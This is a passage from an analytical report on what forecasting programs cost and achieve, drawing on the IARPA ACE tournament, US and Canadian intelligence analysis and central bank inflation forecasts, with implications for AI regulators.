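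The final push, called extremizing, turns an average probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. With the value of 1.5 that Good Judgment used for ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78%. The reason for this adjustment is that forecasters often have different evidence. If three people each reach 70% from separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would be more confident than 70%, but the plain average of their forecasts is still 70%.

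Tetlock and colleagues credit the algorithm with a 35% gain over unweighted averaging. The fourth-year table shows a gain of only 11% for ordinary teams and 6% for superforecasters, so a funder should not plan on 35%. A plausible explanation for the smaller gains is that team members had already shared their evidence, which left less for extremizing to recover.

The choice of aggregation algorithm can still change which system looks best. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events, in which prediction markets beat the simple average of people's stated probabilities. But when the researchers weighted and recalibrated the team forecasts, the teams beat the markets. By the fourth year, Good Judgment had a better market design, with an automated trader that always offered a price. Atanasov and colleagues found no significant difference between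 markets and teams that year. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices improved their score from 0.087 to 0.081, close to the best teams' 0.078.

Anyone can use the formula, but it requires a value for the parameter *a* and weights based on forecasters' track records. Good Judgment estimated both from earlier seasons. A new program on AI would have to borrow values from geopolitical forecasting or wait until enough of its own questions had resolved to estimate them.

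### Why the gains don't add up

Tetlock and colleagues attribute Good Judgment's success to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training, and teamwork, at about 10% each, and to the algorithm, at 35%. These percentages can't be added to get 65% because each has a different baseline. The effect of training is measured against untrained people, that of teamwork against people working alone, and that of recruitment against the other research programs.

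Multiplying the shares of error that each method leaves makes more sense. Training, teamwork and the algorithm would together leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65, or 53% of the control group's error. To reach the reported 60% improvement, something else must remove about a quarter of what is left. That is close to the 23% by which superforecasters beat ordinary teams in the fourth year, when both had the full algorithm. The match may be partly luck, since the training and teamwork figures describe individuals, while the algorithm and superforecaster figures describe combined forecasts.

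Improvements to individuals don't carry over fully to an average of many people. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain why with a model that splits forecasting performance into three parts. Imagine a quantity Z* that is positive exactly when the event happens, and let Z₀ be the forecaster's reading of the evidence about it. Then

bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z₀, Z*)

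noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z*).

Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together, and Var, the variance, measures how much one quantity varies in total. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Information is variation that tracks the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation.

A person forecasting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads moves to 50% on learning that the first came up heads, or to 0% on learning that it came up tails. These changes reflect information. If the person mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, the forecast changes just as much, but the changes are noise.

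Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selection all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even though Good Judgment had designed the training to correct biases. Commoncog quotes Satopää's rule of thumb, from before the paper came out, that about half of the improvement came from less noise, which leaves the other half for less bias and more information combined. In that account, teamwork and selection both added information, but only teamwork reduced bias.

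The split assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did and corrected for them, the model could not separate the three parts. The model also counts everything random and unrelated to the outcome as noise, from a careless reading of the news to trouble turning a hunch into a number.

Averaging also removes noise, and *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that this accounts for almost all of the benefit of simple averaging. The benefits of training and averaging therefore partly overlap, so an agency that relies on three advisers should gain more from the hour of training than one that averages 400 forecasters.

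The fourth-year results fit this. Once the algorithm had combined their forecasts, superforecasters and ordinary teams had nearly identical calibration errors, 0.0045 and 0.004. Atanasov and colleagues found that the superforecasters' whole advantage was in discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Superforecasters scored 0.22 on this measure and ordinary teams 0.185 (higher is better). With a large crowd, then, extra money is best spent on people who know more or reason better about the particular events.

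### What it cost

Only part of the cost is easy to establish. In its call for proposals, IARPA didn't fix the size of the awards, which would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available. In its papers, Good Judgment gives its contract number, D11PC20061, and what the forecasters received, but not the contract's value.

The first year began with 2,246 participants, and those who forecast on enough questions got $150. The second year began with 1,648, who could get $250 each, and the 86% who had returned could get another $100 each. If everyone had qualified, these payments would have totaled about $337,000 in the first year and $554,000 in the second. At the second year's rate, all four years would have cost about $2 million. Superforecasters also got paid trips to workshops after each of the last three seasons.

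Researchers, software and administration must have cost much more, but any figure is a guess. If a team needed the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time staff, at $150,000 to $250,000 each including overhead, its staff would have cost $1.5 million to $5 million a year. Good Judgment would then have cost $8 million to $22 million over four years, including payments to its forecasters. Four similar teams would have added $12 million to $40 million in staff costs over two years, for a total of $20 million to $62 million before the government's own evaluation costs. The staffing figures are assumptions, so this range is only a rough guide to the cost of such a program.

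It also leaves out the time the volunteers donated. Good Judgment paid them at most $554,000. The case study puts forecasting at about an hour a week, but forecasters in the fourth year's training experiment reported about four. At the $20 to $25 an hour that RAND later offered its forecasters, 1,648 people working for 40 weeks would have cost $1.3 million to $1.6 million at one hour a week, and $5.3 million to $6.6 million at four.

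The cheap parts of the program account for most of the accuracy. In the fourth year, untrained individuals working alone scored about 0.19 on average, and trained ones about 0.175. The simple average of the ordinary teams scored 0.114. The algorithm brought that down to 0.102, and replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters brought it down to 0.078. About two thirds of the total drop had therefore come before anyone used an algorithm or a superforecaster. (The comparison is approximate, because the researchers didn't score individuals and crowds in quite the same way.)

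Superforecasters were expensive because Good Judgment had to find them. Its first-year payments of $337,000 come to about $5,600 for each of the 60 people it selected, excluding staff costs, though the payments also bought a year of ordinary forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, scored 0.088 with a simple average, better than 430 ordinary forecasters with the full algorithm. Keeping superforecasters is cheaper than finding them, since 28 people would cost about $67,000 a year at RAND's rate of $200 a month each.

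Smaller organizations can try to find their own superforecasters. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University told Popular Science that he and his colleagues found two among 314 people in a nine-month study. That makes an in-house search possible, but two people provide few forecasts to combine.

Whether the last quarter of the error is worth removing depends on how often it would move a forecast across the decision-maker's threshold.

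### The second round

IARPA followed ACE with two related programs. CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) was meant to produce tools that would help groups of analysts reason better and explain their reasoning, so forecasting accuracy was only part of its purpose. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined human forecasters with statistical models in the hope of answering more questions with less human work.

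These programs had a harder starting point than ACE. ACE's best method in its fourth year scored 0.078, which was 0.036 points better than that year's worst crowd forecast. To improve by the same amount on similar questions, a successor would have to reach 0.042. That means removing 46% of the remaining error, whereas ACE's methods had removed 32% of a larger error. Some of the remaining error also can't be removed, because nobody can foresee every event.

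IARPA also announced the public release of millions of forecasts from ACE (IARPA, 2017), and the researchers published their training methods and formulas. A later program could use all of this for free, as could anyone else, so its return is only what it added. This is a reason to expect fewer Brier points per dollar from the second round, though it does not measure what the two programs achieved. A hybrid system could still repay its cost by matching ACE's accuracy with far fewer people.

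### What does not carry over to AI policy

Three quarters of ACE's questions lasted 153 days or less, and forecasts became much more accurate as a question's end approached. In the second year, trained teams' error was two and a half times as large in a question's first week as in its last. A forecast for a law that takes effect in three years is much more like a first-week forecast than a last-week one, and is probably harder than either.

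Long horizons also slow down any method that depends on track records. Good Judgment could score its forecasters on 85 questions in one season and form elite teams for the next. If the questions took three years to resolve, the first selection would have to wait three years. A funder could instead select people on short questions and hope that the skill transfers, but ACE did not test forecasts that far ahead.

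The tournament's questions also had clear answers, which policymakers' questions often lack. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, gave Popular Science the example of a US threat assessment that expected "friction" over Taiwan to grow. Policymakers care about friction, but nobody can score a forecast of it. Good Judgment's successor company deals with this by writing a cluster of precise questions around a vague one. Somebody then has to judge what the cluster implies about the vague question, and the tournament's scores don't measure how well people do that.

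Governments mostly want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious incident if they adopt a rule and if they don't. IARPA asked for these from the second year and noted that there had been almost no research on how to get them from people. Most questions in the first two years were still plain yes-or-no ones, so the headline gains are weak evidence about forecasts of a policy's effects.

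ACE's forecasters worked mainly from public information. Warren Hatch, a superforecaster who later worked at the successor company, told Popular Science that such forecasts add little when there isn't much public information. AI companies test their strongest models privately before releasing them. Giving forecasters access to those results might improve accuracy more than another hour of training would, but it would require the companies' consent and probably a smaller group of better-paid people bound to secrecy, in place of ACE's nearly unpaid volunteers.

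Rare events are a further problem. In September 2011 ACE asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. Good Judgment's best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a period that long, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. One surprise can't show that the teams' forecasts were unreasonable. But a regulator worried about an AI catastrophe cares mainly about rare events, and a tournament with about a hundred questions a year has too few to show who forecasts them well.

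## What intelligence agencies gained from reforming analysis

Before ACE tested its methods on volunteers, US intelligence agencies had already spent several years changing how their own analysts worked, because of their mistakes about Iraq. In 2002 they told policymakers that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again, and it wasn't. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the sentence, which begins "We assess that". Those words didn't show whether the analysts were 60% sure or 95%.

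In 2004 Congress ordered new standards for analysis. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and express their uncertainty. The 2015 version assigns fixed percentage ranges to words such as "likely". Agencies also taught structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for questioning one's own reasoning.

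People judging such reforms can easily mistake caution for accuracy. The agencies had missed the attacks of September 2001 and then raised a false alarm over Iraq. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, warn of "accountability ping-pong", in which agencies react to each failure by becoming more tolerant of the opposite error. Such a shift could make forecasts less valuable to the regulator with the $1 billion safeguard, whose warning system has a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. If the forecasters halve their false alarms by warning less often, and their hit rate drops to 50%, the system's value falls from $260 million a year to $220 million.

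### Standards and structured techniques

One of Directive 203's standards is that analysts make accurate judgments, but Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US agencies do not systematically check whether they do. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many intelligence officials resist scientific measurement and prefer critical review. A reviewer can confirm that a report weighs its sources and discusses alternatives, but the report can still be wrong. Without scores on comparable questions from before and after 2007, nobody can say how much the standards improved accuracy.

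Structured techniques have had a little more testing. In the best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists possible explanations and evidence in a table, marks where they conflict, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Thomas Fingar, formerly the top US analyst, wrote in 2011 that analysts mostly had no "empirical basis" for choosing one method over another.

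In a 2018 study, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned this technique and to others from the same cohort who had not. The untrained analysts did slightly better. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The study tested only one technique on one artificial problem, so it doesn't show that structured techniques fail in general. Still, an agency should want better evidence than this before paying to train thousands of analysts in a method, and testing the method would cost far less than the training.

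### Fixed meanings for words

The case for fixed meanings is older than the Iraq failure. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. Directive 203 now offers seven levels, each with a synonym or two:

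| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Friedman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy forecasters lose by using such words. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, and rounded each to the middle of its band, so 60% and 78% both became 67.5%. They repeated this with three bands, to imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and with two, to imitate "we assess". The table shows how much rounding worsened the median question's Brier score, with the mean in brackets.

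| Forecasters | Directive 203's seven terms | Three confidence levels | "We assess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% (0.7%) | 7% (12%) | 22% (31%) |
| Trained teams | 0.9% (0.8%) | 11% (18%) | 30% (49%) |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% (6.1%) | 55% (236%) | 142% (562%) |

The superforecasters' means look alarming because their scores were often close to zero, so a small absolute change can multiply them many times. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. With only two bands, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as large. The medians are a better guide. Measured by medians, moving from "we assess" to the directive's seven terms recovers almost all the lost accuracy, and moving to exact numbers adds very little except for the best forecasters.

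That result favors the directive, but it was calculated from other people's forecasts, without any analyst putting a forecast into words or any reader interpreting the wording. The calculation also assumes that analysts use the approved terms. The agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to those terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them and gave only confidence levels.

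The loss can also be large for a particular decision even when it is small on average. Our regulator should buy the safeguard when the probability exceeds 25%, which falls inside the band for "unlikely". A regulator who hears only that word has to assume something like 32.5%, and so buys the safeguard even when the analyst's estimate was 21%. The scale is worse for catastrophes. When the possible loss was $1 trillion, the threshold for acting was 0.1%, but the directive has no term for anything below 1%. Analysts who write about such disasters should give numbers, which cost nothing extra.

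### How accurate ordinary analysis is

The best measurements of working analysts' accuracy come from Canada. The Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic intelligence unit had its 15 analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, then removed the numbers before the reports went out. Mandel and Barnes collected the forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 and had two experts from outside the division determine what had happened.

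The 1,514 forecasts that could be scored had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. Using the overall rate at which the predicted events happened as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' error was 69% lower. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague to score cleanly, but including them with partial credit raised the score only to 0.090.

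This is impressive, but the analysts chose what to predict, and they could predict that something would not happen. For example, they forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Always predicting no change might have done quite well on such questions, and Mandel and Barnes don't report a score for that method. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, their follow-up on 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, they again found good calibration and no sign that easy topics explained it. In the 2014 study, the analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. But those experts answered different questions, and the 2014 study has no scores for the analysts from before a reform, so it can't show whether reform made them more accurate.

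The study does suggest a cheap way to improve accuracy, however. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, especially on the questions that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes applied the same extremizing formula that Good Judgment used, with *a* set to 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. This removed nearly all the calibration error and would lower the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060. They chose 2.2 to fit these forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. Another agency's analysts might also be overconfident and need the opposite correction.

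An agency has to score its forecasts to know how accurate they are. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking all 1,943 numbered forecasts would have taken about 420 hours spread over more than six years, which is very little for an intelligence division.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) is the main evidence on US reports. Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports published between 2012 and 2014 and posted them on the agencies' classified prediction market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and judged what probability they implied for each question. The analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading. The market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome on average,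 compared with 0.416 for those inferred from the reports.

Traders in the market had more recent news than the reports contained, because at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the posting of its questions. That probably explains only part of the gap. When the readers took current events into account, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394, and the market's lead was smaller, not larger, on questions posted after longer delays.

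*Too soon to tell…* (Mandel, 2019) calculated Brier scores from the same data. The last two rows below are comparisons calculated from the share of events that happened (18 of 99). They are approximate because Mandel's averages give more weight to questions with more readers.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reports, as interpreted by readers | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
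| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
| Always "no" | 0.18 |
| Always 18% | 0.15 |

Before opening the report, the readers, working alone, were about as accurate as a prediction market with thousands of members. Mandel also argues that they could not have set aside their own opinions when interpreting the reports. Readers who were poor forecasters also interpreted the reports in ways that made them look inaccurate. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary*, reply that anyone's two forecasts of the same event will be correlated. They estimate that readers' opinions explain only about 12% of the variation in their interpretations. They add that they set out to measure the reports as readers understood them, so misreading is part of the result.

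Lehner and Stastny's last point seems right for a buyer. A policymaker who misreads a report is as badly off as one who correctly reads a wrong report. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the highest and lowest interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. If misreading is much of the problem, an agency can remedy it by printing numerical probabilities in its reports, which doesn't require a prediction market.

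More worryingly, the market did no better than always predicting that an event wouldn't happen, and the reports did much worse. Nobody would have known in advance that so few of the events would happen, and a report that warns of unlikely dangers may still be useful. But when readers took a report to mean that an event had about a 70% chance of happening, it happened only a third of the time. Policymakers would need to know that before acting on the warnings, and they can't unless someone records the forecasts and their outcomes.

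### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote, citing a participant in the Good Judgment project, that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to secret intercepts. People have since repeated this as a finding that superforecasters beat the CIA, usually citing an unpublished study by IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

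The finished study can't have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than a fifth of its 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment's successor company, note this in a correction of the company's own claims. They don't know what Ignatius had seen.

During ACE's third year, Goldstein and colleagues compared intelligence analysts' forecasts from a classified prediction market with forecasts from a Good Judgment poll. Good Judgment's forecasters entered probabilities in the poll, and an algorithm weighted them and pushed them closer to 0% or 100%. The poll's forecasts had 34.7% less error than the market's. The methods differed because the analysts had a market but no poll, and Good Judgment had no market reserved for superforecasters until the following year. The poll also included ordinary volunteers, so the study can't show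 how accurate the superforecasters were on their own.

Most of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined rather than who made them. The research consultancy Arb reviewed the study in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Good Judgment's volunteers did a third better than the analysts' market when an algorithm combined their forecasts, about as well when they traded in a market of their own, and notably worse when their forecasts were simply averaged. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though this matters less because several others came within 2% of it.

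The evidence doesn't include a poll of analysts combined with the same algorithm, so other explanations remain possible. Good Judgment paid its volunteers, while the analysts traded for points. Some analysts may have given secret information too much weight or traded on subjects outside their specialty. A classified market is also open only to people with clearances, and prices are less reliable when few people trade. But the market format is not necessarily a handicap, since Atanasov and colleagues found that Good Judgment's markets were as accurate as its polls a year later.

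The study still supports a narrower claim that is useful to a buyer. A pool of cheap outsiders with public information and a good algorithm beat a market of analysts with access to secrets. Even when both groups used markets, the analysts' access gave them no visible advantage, at least on questions that ACE could later settle. The study doesn't show that a superforecaster is more accurate than an analyst who specializes in the subject.

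### What happened to the tools

The classified market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how it ended. IARPA develops methods, not permanent services, so it needed another office to take over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took charge of the market for a while and then handed it back. IARPA decided that running it was not its job, and the funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime, or roughly one report for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts.

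ACE's polls had even less effect. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put poll forecasts into finished reports, though the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training course.

Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Officials from 41 departments made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, and about 200 people took part regularly. Because they could use only public information, they could log in from home. In October 2020 their forecasts on Mozambique suggested a higher risk of jihadist attacks than officials had assumed, and others in government took a closer look. That is an early sign of influence, but one case is not enough to judge the platform's accuracy. It is unclear whether the platform still operates on that scale.

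The RAND Forecasting Initiative began as Foretell, a public platform for questions about technology policy at Georgetown University. It moved to the University of Maryland, where it became INFER, and then to RAND, a policy research organization. It was still offering to pay forecasters in 2025. It has outlasted the classified market, but because it is outside government, it has to persuade officials to use its forecasts.

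According to Jewish World Review, the Swedish Defense Research Agency runs a poll called Glimt with the Ukrainian government and sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence. ACE's polls didn't deliver forecasts to a customer in this way, but delivery doesn't establish that anyone in Ukraine has decided differently as a result.

### Why agencies didn't use them

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security officials who knew the American tools. They sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and one answer could count toward several.

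- 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who have built careers on expertise have little reason to promote a system that ignores rank and might expose their mistakes.
- 56% pointed to a lack of interest in probabilities among analysts and policymakers.
- 48% said that people didn't know how accurate the tools were.
- Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use or that their reasoning was hard to follow.

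These percentages are rough. The researchers found many of the officials through earlier forecasting projects, and their main question was how to help new projects survive, not why the old ones had failed. Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, also identifies practical obstacles, including where in the bureaucracy a platform sits and how its managers write the questions.

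Some analysts also avoid numbers because, they told Lehner and Stastny, readers take a figure such as 70% for the result of a formal statistical analysis. It seems analysts could address this worry by adding a sentence explaining that the figure is a judgment, instead of leaving the number out.

Spending more on better forecasts could not have removed the two most common obstacles, which were that established analysts felt threatened by forecasting tools and that policymakers didn't want probabilities. A more accurate tool is at least as threatening to those analysts, and policymakers who don't want probabilities won't want better ones. The prediction market would also have needed a permanent owner and a place in the process for writing reports. Neither requires much research, but both need the support of someone senior.

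### Comparing the gains with the budget

US intelligence cost $54.6 billion in fiscal 2011, the year ACE's forecasting began, according to a news report that Mandel and Barnes cite. If the earlier guesses about staffing are right, ACE's five teams may have cost $20 million to $62 million in total, or 0.04% to 0.11% of that one year's budget.

The comparison is flawed because it makes almost any forecasting program look like a bargain. Most of the budget goes to sources such as satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and better probabilities don't make any of those cheaper. Much of the information they produce, such as the location of a missile, is valuable whether or not anyone makes a forecast from it. A budget also records what a government spends rather than what it gains, so making forecasts 30% more accurate does not make intelligence worth 30%, or $16 billion, more.

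Mandel argues that intelligence failures can cost billions or even trillions of dollars, so small improvements in accuracy easily justify spending millions. This argument is better because it starts from the losses, but it assumes that the improved forecasts reach someone who can prevent the loss. The forecasts from the classified market mostly didn't reach anyone who could.

It is more useful to divide a program's own cost by the number of times its forecasts reached a decision-maker. If the classified market cost $2 million a year, which is only a guess, it would have cost $20 million over ten years, or $1 million to $2 million for each report that cited it. If each citation had a 2% chance of changing a decision, a changed decision would have to be worth $50 million to $100 million on average for the market to break even. Some national security decisions are worth that much. But if analysts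 had cited the same forecasts in 200 reports, with the same 2% chance each time, the break-even value would have been $5 million.

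## What permanent forecasting staffs buy: central banks and weather services

The intelligence agencies' prediction market closed partly because no office wanted to take responsibility for it. Central banks and weather services don't have that problem, since they have employed forecasters for decades and every forecast has users who are expecting it.

Central banks have to forecast inflation because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices. If they waited until inflation was visibly too high, they would be too late to prevent it. AI regulators have the same difficulty, so the central banks' record is a fair guide to what a permanent forecasting staff might achieve.

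### What central banks spend

Most economists at the US Federal Reserve Board in Washington work in three divisions. The White House's *Financing Vehicles and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve* (2026) gives 2026 estimates of $123 million for Research and Statistics, $64 million for Monetary Affairs and $56 million for International Finance, a total of $243 million. In its 2025 budget, the Federal Reserve gave these divisions 734 positions and $240 million, about $327,000 per position. The $240 million excludes central computing and management, which have their own budget lines, and the economists at the regional Reserve Banks.

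Much of this money pays for work other than forecasting. The Federal Reserve's *Division of Research & Statistics* (2025) shows 370 staff in about twenty sections. Six of them, including Labor Markets and Prices & Wages, deal directly with the economic outlook. Others survey households, study risks at financial firms or run the library. If the sections are of similar size, about 100 people work on the outlook, at a cost of $34 million a year. If the other two divisions devote the same share of their staff to it, the total is about 200 people and $65 million a year. These are guesses, since the Fed doesn't report forecasting separately and the same economist may work on a forecast one week and a research article the next. But even $34 million is six times Good Judgment's highest likely annual cost.

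The Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) puts the cost of monetary analysis and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, at £66 million for the year to February 2026, up from £55 million the year before. Again there is no separate figure for forecasting, but a staff survey reported in Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, gives some idea of the share. Among the 120 respondents, all from teams that contribute to the forecast, 73% of those without doctorates and 45% of those with doctorates spent a substantial or moderate amount of their time on the forecast or related analysis. If forecasting accounts for between a third and two thirds of the £66 million, it costs £22 million to £44 million a year.

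### The Fed's lead and how it shrank

In 2000 the economists Christina and David Romer published the best-known evidence that this kind of money buys accuracy. The Fed keeps its staff forecasts secret for about five years and then releases them, so Romer and Romer could compare them with commercial forecasts from the same dates. They estimated how much weight each forecast deserved in an equation of this form:

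inflation = a + b × (Fed forecast) + c × (commercial forecast) + error.

If each forecast contained useful information that the other lacked, b and c would both be well above zero. Romer and Romer found that b was close to one and c was close to zero, so someone who had seen both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one.

Their data ended in 1991. In a 2008 paper, Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 and found that the Fed had lost most of its lead. It was still better at forecasting inflation over very short horizons, but it had no advantage over longer ones and none in forecasting economic growth. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters had also become less accurate relative to very simple methods.

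Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had already tested one of these methods in 2001. Their "no change" rule needs only one published number, because it predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Over roughly fifteen years of US data, it did at least as well as standard models that predict inflation from unemployment, and as well as the Fed's staff.

Some of the Fed's earlier lead may have come from knowing its own intentions rather than from better analysis, according to work by Guisinger and colleagues cited in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025). Private forecasters had to guess what the Fed would do with interest rates, while its staff had a much better idea. An AI company has the same kind of advantage in forecasting its own releases. A government can't get that advantage by hiring more forecasters and would have to ask the company for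 the information.

### The Bank of England against simple rules

Coroneo evaluated the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 2014 to 2023, a period that includes the 2022 surge in inflation. The table shows the average size of the forecast errors in percentage points. The "no change" forecast here repeats the latest inflation figure, and the "trend model" is a small statistical model that predicts inflation from its recent values.

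| Horizon | Bank, 2014–18 | No change | Trend model | Bank, 2019–23 | No change | Trend model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| One quarter | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| One year | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Two years | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| Three years | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

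The Bank's proportional lead over the trend model was largest for the current quarter, where its error was about a third of the model's in both periods. For that quarter, the staff mostly work out what is already happening by adding up forecasts for the prices of individual goods and services. A year ahead, the Bank's error was 20% lower than the trend model's in the calm years and 15% lower in the turbulent ones. In the later period, the Bank's forecasts two and three years ahead were no more accurate than the trend model's.

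The Bank's good long-range results in the calm years are also somewhat weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because its forecasts for two and three years ahead stay close to the 2% inflation target. Always forecasting 2% would have given similar results without any staff, and it would be a harder baseline to beat than either of the two in the table.

Each half of the sample has only 20 quarters, so the choice of penalty for misses can also determine whether the Bank's lead is statistically significant. When Coroneo scored the later period by the size of each miss, without squaring it, the Bank beat "no change" at every horizon by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the trend model up to a year ahead. The results were weaker with squared misses. Squaring makes one miss of 8 points count as much as 64 misses of 1 point, so the misses from the 2022 surge outweigh all the others.

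Coroneo also tried a lopsided penalty that may suit AI policy better than either:

penalty = exp(αe) − αe − 1,

where e is the outcome minus the forecast. With α set to 0.5, forecasting 4 points too low costs 4.4, while forecasting 4 points too high costs only 1.1. A regulator who fears a late warning more than a false alarm could score numerical forecasts, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, in this way.

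### Errors that everyone shared

Beating a simple rule is a modest achievement if outside forecasters do equally well. Coroneo compared the Bank with about 30 professional forecasters whose predictions the UK Treasury collects. Across several horizons and ways of penalizing errors, she found one significant difference. The Bank did better at a one-year horizon, but only when forecasting too high was penalized more heavily than forecasting too low.

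Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, made a similar comparison that included other central banks. He used the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives extra weight to big misses. These are the results for inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
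| Average of private UK forecasters | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Everyone's errors rose sharply in the last period. Differences between countries are hard to interpret because the jump in natural gas prices hurt Britain and the euro area more than some other economies. Private UK forecasters are a better comparison, since they were predicting the same number at about the same time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so the two missed in the same direction by nearly the same amount almost every time.

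This is shared error, which averaging reduces very little. If two forecasters have errors of the same size with correlation ρ, the error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large. Averaging therefore cuts the error by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by less than 1% if their correlation is 0.97. In the last period, averaging the Bank's forecast with the private forecasters' would have left its error at about 4.6 points.

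The comparison may be a little unfair to the Bank. Private forecasters can read what it publishes, and Coroneo notes that both groups may rely on the same market expectations about interest rates. If the Bank stopped forecasting, the private forecasts might get worse, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

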